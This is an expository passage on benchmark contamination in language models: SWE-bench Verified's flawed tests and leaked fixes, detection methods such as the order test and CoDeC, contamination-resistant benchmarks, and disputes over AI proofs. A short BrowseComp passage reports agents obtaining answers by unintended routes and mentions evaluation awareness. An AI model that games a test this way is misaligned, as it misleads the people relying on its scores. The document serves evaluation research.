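Newer models do well on many classic problems, but their success doesn't always extend to other tests. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, the models outscored people in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. When asked how common certain words are, they still showed signs of the availability heuristic, in which people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and the strength of the effect varied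 with the language. Avena and colleagues' disguised paradoxes, described earlier, show more directly that a high score on a famous problem can overstate how well a model handles the same logic in a new story.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of software-repair agents. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent reads a description of the fault and changes the code, then hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it had found two separate problems, faulty tests and leaked solutions.

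To look for faulty tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct repair with a different name would fail.
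- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

These flaws would lower scores even if nothing had leaked. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without leakage. The 83.6% ceiling is rough because some flawed tasks may be solvable with luck, and the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

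The leaked solutions came from the same open-source projects, which many developers use as training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, but this wasn't clear from the task description. GPT-5.2's trace included the setting's name and the approximate software version that introduced it.

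OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solutions, so a second judge model checked that its questions had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one task from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its repair from the task's number. These answers show that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks had leaked, so nobody can use the inflation formula to correct the scores.

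The two problems make each other worse. An agent that works out a correct repair may fail a narrow test because it chose a different function name, while one that remembers the original repair will know the name and pass. As scores near the ceiling, further gains depend increasingly on such knowledge. If recall explained all 31 of GPT-5.2's suspicious successes, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score.

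Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks and saw no model reproduce a complete fix.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can come across a benchmark's answers even if its training data was clean. This is a particular risk for BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts online. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected two models' BrowseComp scores after improving its checks for runs in which a model had obtained answers in ways the test didn't intend. The corrections accompanied a report on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test.

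The improved checks flagged 11 questions in the run where several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For single-agent runs, Anthropic instead marked newly flagged solutions as wrong. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, this affected nine solutions and lowered that model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

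Rerunning the questions without the leaks gives a better estimate of how much the leaks raised the score than marking every flagged answer wrong. Marking them wrong would have removed all 11 of Opus's flagged successes, but the model lost only three in the rerun. The original 11 answers still provide no evidence that Opus could find the facts by itself, even where it later did.

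## Detecting leaked test data and building tests that resist it

How an examiner can test for a suspected leak depends on what they can access. Few outsiders can read a model's training data, but more can obtain its token probabilities (the probability it assigns to each successive token of a text), and anyone who can use the model can study its outputs.

| Access | Method | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|
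| Training data | Text search | The data contains long runs of words from the test. |
| Token probabilities | Membership test | The model finds the test items unusually predictable. |
| Token probabilities | Order test | The model finds the published order of the items likelier than shuffled orders. |
| Token probabilities | CoDeC | Another item from the same test makes the model less confident. |
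| Outputs only | Masked option | The model can supply a wrong answer option that the examiner has hidden. |
| Outputs only | Twin test | The model scores lower on a new test of the same kind. |
| Outputs only | Truncated reasoning | When it must answer at once, the model does better on the original questions than on new versions. |

### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks in the training data for every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a test item. The examiner flags the item if the share of runs found there passes a threshold. "Ana buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note" has 13 words, so it contains six such runs. Five of them would match a web page that has the same sentence with "Ben" in place of "Ana", but none would match a page that says "Ben hands over £20 for four pens at £3 apiece". A search by meaning, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues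 used, would find the second page, but it also turns up ordinary teaching material.

Text search can also raise false alarms. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. A search will find those passages in the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia, even if the model never saw the questions. They add that software bugs have caused developers' own filters to fail, and that outsiders have to trust the developer when the data is secret.

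### Tests that use token probabilities

Membership tests rely on the fact that training on a text makes it more predictable to the model. The simplest version averages the log-probabilities of an item's tokens and flags the item if the average is high, but this can also flag easy text that the model never trained on. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, because text from the training data rarely contains tokens that the model rates as very unlikely. The Zlib ratio adjusts for how much a standard program can compress the text.

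A common measure of such tests is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) applied the three tests to whole datasets, using 13 models with public training data. The AUC was 75.7% for the simple average, 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for the Zlib ratio. The scores of seen and unseen datasets overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them cleanly.

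The order test looks for something that an easy text can't imitate. Creators publish a benchmark as a file with its items in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may learn which item follows which. Oren and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Cut the file into about 50 groups of neighbouring items.
2. Record the log-probability of each group in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each group many times and record the average log-probability of the shuffled versions.
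4. Subtract the second figure from the first, and use a *t*-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

If the creators shuffled the items before publishing them, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to favor the published order than any other. At the 5% level, the test then wrongly flags only about 5% of clean files.

To validate the order test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that contained ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The order test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

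The guarantee fails if the published order isn't random, because any model may assign a higher probability to a file that puts similar items side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore tested BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical research papers, and GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files for at least one of these two models, so the order of those files was probably not random.

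The order test has given conflicting results on public models. Oren and colleagues found little sign of leaks in four models across eight benchmarks. Their lowest *p*-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the method on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except the base version of Gemma, at a strict *p*-value threshold of 0.001. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, groups questions about the same passage, which could cause false alarms, but that should have affected the base version of Gemma too.

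Zawalski and colleagues propose CoDeC, a method that measures the average log-probability a model assigns to an item, then compares it with the average the same model assigns when another item from the same dataset is placed before it.

score = items that became less likely / all items

An example from a dataset the model has not seen usually makes the next item more predictable, because it shows the model what kind of text to expect. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and the extra text can disrupt its recall. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of a leak, one below 60% as no evidence of a leak, and anything between as ambiguous. They also advise comparing several models on the same dataset.

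CoDeC's AUC was 99.9% on the same 13 models. The comparison somewhat favors CoDeC, because the seen datasets were mostly broad collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, three books and an office chat log. The method may therefore have partly been distinguishing kinds of text rather than detecting training data. A second experiment avoids this problem by scoring the same datasets before and after training on them, and the score rose above 90% each time.

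CoDeC also has clear failures. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, and they can't all have leaked. Zawalski and colleagues traced this to heavy training for chat, which made the model prone to ending the text and beginning a reply. Unseen datasets with very varied items can score as high as 60%, because seeing one item doesn't help the model predict the next. A dataset of near-identical items scores low even if the model trained on it. After training on some MMLU questions, a model also scored high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen, so CoDeC detects training on the same type of question as well as on exact copies.

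How to interpret results from this test depends heavily on the comparison model. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K, both well below the red-flag threshold. But Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is older than both benchmarks, scored 14.9% and 1.3%, and Senatorov and colleagues conclude that much of MATH is solvable by recall. The scores don't establish this, because the difference could also come from training on similar problems. Pythia is a reasonable reference because it is known to be clean, but it is also a much smaller and older model.

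### Tests that use only outputs

In the masked-option test, also called TS-Guessing, the examiner shows the model a multiple-choice question, says which option is right, hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply the hidden text. A model that often reproduces the exact words has probably seen the questions before. The test fails when the hidden option is easy to guess. For example, if the visible options are north, south and east, a model can work out that the fourth is west without having seen the question.

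A twin test compares scores on a public benchmark with scores on a new one of the same kind. The best-known example is GSM1K, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) as a counterpart to GSM8K. Some models did worse on the new questions, which suggested that they had fitted the old test too closely. The strongest models did almost as well on GSM1K as on GSM8K, and the researchers took this as a sign that these models had learned to solve such problems.

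A fall in score from old questions to new ones suggests leakage only if it is larger than chance would produce. If a model scores 90% on 1,000 old questions and 88% on 1,000 new ones, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a two-point fall could easily be chance. Even a larger fall may only mean that the new questions are harder.

A twin test can also miss a leak when the model reasons well, because the model solves the new questions anyway. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers say they trained it on GSM8K's practice questions. The model solved 95.8% of a sample of those questions and 96.2% of versions with new stories and numbers.

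Lan and colleagues therefore make the model answer without reasoning first, by starting its reply with words such as "The final answer is". For closed models, they can only instruct the model to give nothing but the answer. They then compare accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on versions with new wording and new numbers of similar size. The first three rows of the table cover questions the models had trained on, and the last two cover GSM1K, which appeared after their training.

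| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

The models had apparently learned to go straight from a familiar question to its answer. Rewording the question only weakened this link, but changing the numbers broke it. A small change to the numbers can also make a sum much harder to do without writing anything down, but the clean questions, which controlled for this, showed no significant gap.

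Lan and colleagues convert the *p*-value *p* of the gap into a "contamination confidence" *C* between 0.5 and 1:

*B* = 1 / (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*)

*C* = *B* / (*B* + 1)

This holds for *p* up to about 0.37, and above that *C* stays at 0.5. A *p*-value of 0.05 gives *B* = 2.46 and *C* = 0.71. *C* is an upper limit on the probability of a leak, assuming a leak and no leak were equally likely beforehand. Lan and colleagues say that *C* also captures how severe the contamination is, but it depends heavily on sample size. In one of their experiments, accuracy was 28% on the original questions and 18% on the new versions. With that same gap, *C* was 0.578 for 50 questions and 0.794 for 100.

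The method flagged GPT-4o on GSM8K and MATH-500, with scores of 0.855 and 0.984. GPT-5.1 scored about 0.55 on both, close to the baseline. Lan and colleagues make no claim about GPT-5.1's training data based on these scores.

### An audit that used three methods

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* audits MMLU on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, using a text search, rewording and masking. The auditors had no access to training data, so they searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, or six of its nine questions.

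The audit also gives an "estimated performance gain" of four percentage points, which the auditors calculated rather than measured. They multiplied the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04). A page on the web may also never have entered a model's training data.

The average fall in their rewording test was 7.0 points, as described earlier, but it is listed as 11.5 in another table in the same paper. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, gained 8.9 points on the plain paraphrases. Questions in its own phrasing may have been easier for it to answer, but with about 100 questions, a change of that size could also be chance.

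For the masking test, the auditors hid either a wrong answer option or a long word in the question. They flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions across the models and concluded that the models had memorised most of them. Much of that figure comes from the hidden words, which the models restored exactly 47.4% of the time. The auditors compare this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes random guesses from the whole vocabulary. But most readers could fill the gap in "How much ___ does Ana get from her £20 note?" without having seen the question before. To find the false-alarm rate, the auditors would need to run the same test on unpublished questions.

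DeepSeek-R1 never restored a hidden word or option exactly, yet 76.6% of its guesses at hidden options shared at least half their words with the original. It also answered only 29.2% of the unaltered questions correctly, barely better than guessing. The auditors call this "distributed memorization", meaning that the model has stored the ideas but not the wording. An error in parsing the model's replies seems a simpler explanation. If R1 wrote long replies, for instance, they could share many words with an option without ever matching it exactly.

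The web search and the masking test rank the subject areas alike, with science and technology the most contaminated. The auditors say the rewording test gives the same ranking, but in that test the largest falls were in law and ethics, and mathematics was among the least affected subjects.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose 100 of 200 benchmarks have leaked to a model, and a detection method flags 40% of the leaked benchmarks and 5% of the clean ones. Of the 45 benchmarks it flags, 40 (89%) have leaked, so a positive result is strong evidence of a leak. Of the 155 it doesn't flag, 60 have leaked, so a negative result lowers the chance of a leak only from 50% to 39%.

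The order test's detection rate depends on what leaked. It can miss a single copy of a file, and it can't detect items that reached the model one by one from web pages, since those never appeared in the published order.

Leak-detection methods that depend on exact text fail when questions are reworded. Lan and colleagues ran a membership test that compares each item with altered copies of itself and reports a leak only if the score is at least 0.85. On MATH questions that Qwen2.5-Math had trained on, the score was 0.730 for the original wording and 0.191 for reworded versions, so the test missed both. They also gave the model the first 40% of each question and 16 attempts to complete and solve it. The model succeeded on 38.6% of the original questions but only 19.1% of the reworded ones.

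Translating test questions removes even more of the evidence that they leaked. Abbas and colleagues ran two detection methods on the models whose English MMLU scores had risen after training on Arabic versions of the questions. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, had an AUC between 33% and 44%, which is no better than guessing. They also shuffled the answer options, hid a wrong one, and checked whether the model gave its old letter. Llama did this 64.5% of the time after training on half the translated questions, compared with 25% by chance. Qwen3 stayed close to chance or below it, and Mistral, which had gained the most in accuracy, stayed near zero.

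Abbas and colleagues suggest detecting leaked questions by asking each one in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the three answers agree. Independent guesses on four options would agree about 6% of the time. Qwen3's agreement rose from 9% to 80% after training on half the questions. But Mistral's agreement changed only modestly, and a model that knows the subject will also give the same answer in every language.

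Truncating the reasoning works better on paraphrased questions. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on six reworded versions of half the questions in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The method flagged that half with near certainty and gave the other half scores of 0.55 to 0.64. But it would not flag a model that had practised a type of question until it could answer new versions equally well. Lan and colleagues think that is correct, because such a model has learned to solve the problem. Their view calls for caution, because in Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment the gain spread to the unleaked half. A twin test would have found no gap there, even though the skill may have been narrow.

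### Tests that are harder to leak

A benchmark's creators can prevent most accidental leaks by keeping the questions or answers secret and running the scoring themselves. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) object in *VarBench* that central scoring is slow and stops researchers from studying a model's errors. Outsiders also can't check the questions for mistakes, which matters given the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. When the model is closed, the questions can't be kept fully secret, because the examiner has to send them to the developer's computers. Developers who can submit many versions of a model can still tune it to the score.

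Another option is to use only questions newer than the model. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, point out that this relies on the developer's stated training cutoff, and outsiders can't tell whether training continued afterwards. New questions take work to write and must be replaced when the next model arrives. It is also hard to make them exactly as difficult as the old ones, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

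Tests built from templates take less work to renew because only the values need to change. For VarBench, a language model turned each GSM8K question into a template, wrote a short program to compute the answer and proposed a range for each value. People then checked the results, changing about 60% of the ranges, correcting 15% of the programs and finding seven wrong answers in the original benchmark. Once this work is done, a computer can generate a new test for every evaluation.

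On VarBench, which puts new numbers into GSM8K questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 62.1% and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 75.8% to 39.4%. Qian and colleagues think it very likely that many models' training data included GSM8K. But their new numbers were often harder. In one original question, Marisa gets $5 a day, buys four lollipops at 25 cents each and saves the rest for 5 days. In the new version, she gets $68 a day, buys five lollipops at 52 cents each and saves for 76 days. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed with the new numbers in GSM-Symbolic, so the choice of numbers probably explains much of its fall on VarBench. GPT-5.1 scored about the same on original and renumbered GSM8K questions (54.9% and 53.7%), even when Lan and colleagues made it answer immediately.

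Qian and colleagues replaced the answer options in multiple-choice tests instead of numbers. For example, the new options for "Which technology was developed most recently?" might be a smartphone, a typewriter, a radio and a bicycle. Scores fell much less than on GSM8K. The models may have seen less of these tests in training, or new options may be easier to handle than new numbers.

Generated puzzles don't have to be based on existing questions. Musawi and Lu use the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "pen" into "shq". They want a test that measures a well-defined ability, gives no advantage to a model that has seen earlier items, stays equally difficult over time and is easy to renew. A program can produce any number of these puzzles, all using the same rule.

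In December 2024, GPT-4o got 82% of ordinary English texts right with a shift of 3, but only 40% with a shift of 6 and 34% with a shift of 9. Shifts of 3 are the most common online, so familiarity may explain the gap. With nonsense words and a shift of 3, it scored 16%. Nonsense words may also be harder because models read text in tokens that can contain several letters. In February 2025, Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, and it failed every time, twice by only swapping the last two letters. These results are too old to show what current models can do.

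The cipher test also shows the limits of such puzzles. A model can't memorise every cipher, but a developer can train it on millions of them, and its score would then reflect practice on one rule. The ability being tested is narrow too. When Musawi and Lu had GPT-4o write a program and ran the code themselves, the output was correct every time, so an agent that can run code would probably get full marks.

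Creators can also keep a benchmark public and publish a contamination audit with its leaderboard. Zawalski and colleagues have run CoDeC on more than 40 models and keep an updated table of scores online. Such audits can take little work. A hundred items are enough for a stable CoDeC score, and Oren and colleagues could run the order test on 65 files in under a day with a 7-billion-parameter model. Oren and colleagues ask creators to shuffle their items before publication and to say that they did, because shuffling makes the order test valid and takes almost no effort. The main obstacle is access, because many closed models don't supply the token probabilities that both methods need. An audit also only warns readers about a leak, and it has to be repeated for each new model.

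### Unsolved problems

A model can't recall the published answer to a problem nobody has solved, so the mathematical results of 2026 are unusually strong evidence against simple recall. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force.

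The agents may still have drawn on published methods, as mathematicians do. In October, OpenAI released a proof that a quantum theory called Yang–Mills is well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Using known methods is not irrational, but it affects how much of the achievement belongs to the model.

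Unsolved problems have other weaknesses as a benchmark. Each can be used only once, nobody knows its difficulty in advance, and developers can announce successes without mentioning failures. OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts is more informative than most announcements because the number of attempts is known. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that treating famous problems as a benchmark also harms mathematics, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding.

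With unsolved problems, the concern is leaked unpublished work rather than published answers. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science reported both accounts, as did KDnuggets in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026).

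On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that blowup can occur without any outside force, which they made with heavy use of AI (Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, November 2026). The proof shows that their approach was productive, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in September.

If the prompts had entered the model's training data, the agents might have recalled parts of the argument. If OpenAI's staff had only heard that a certain method was promising, they could have pointed the agents towards it. The agents would still have had to construct the proof, but they would have skipped choosing among many approaches, which is often a large part of the work.

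None of the detection methods above was designed for such a case, which has no published test file to search for and no twin problem to compare. A proof checker can confirm that the argument is valid but can't show where its ideas came from. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need the instructions that the agents received, their trajectories, dated records of what OpenAI's staff had heard, and proof of what happened to Buckmaster's prompts.
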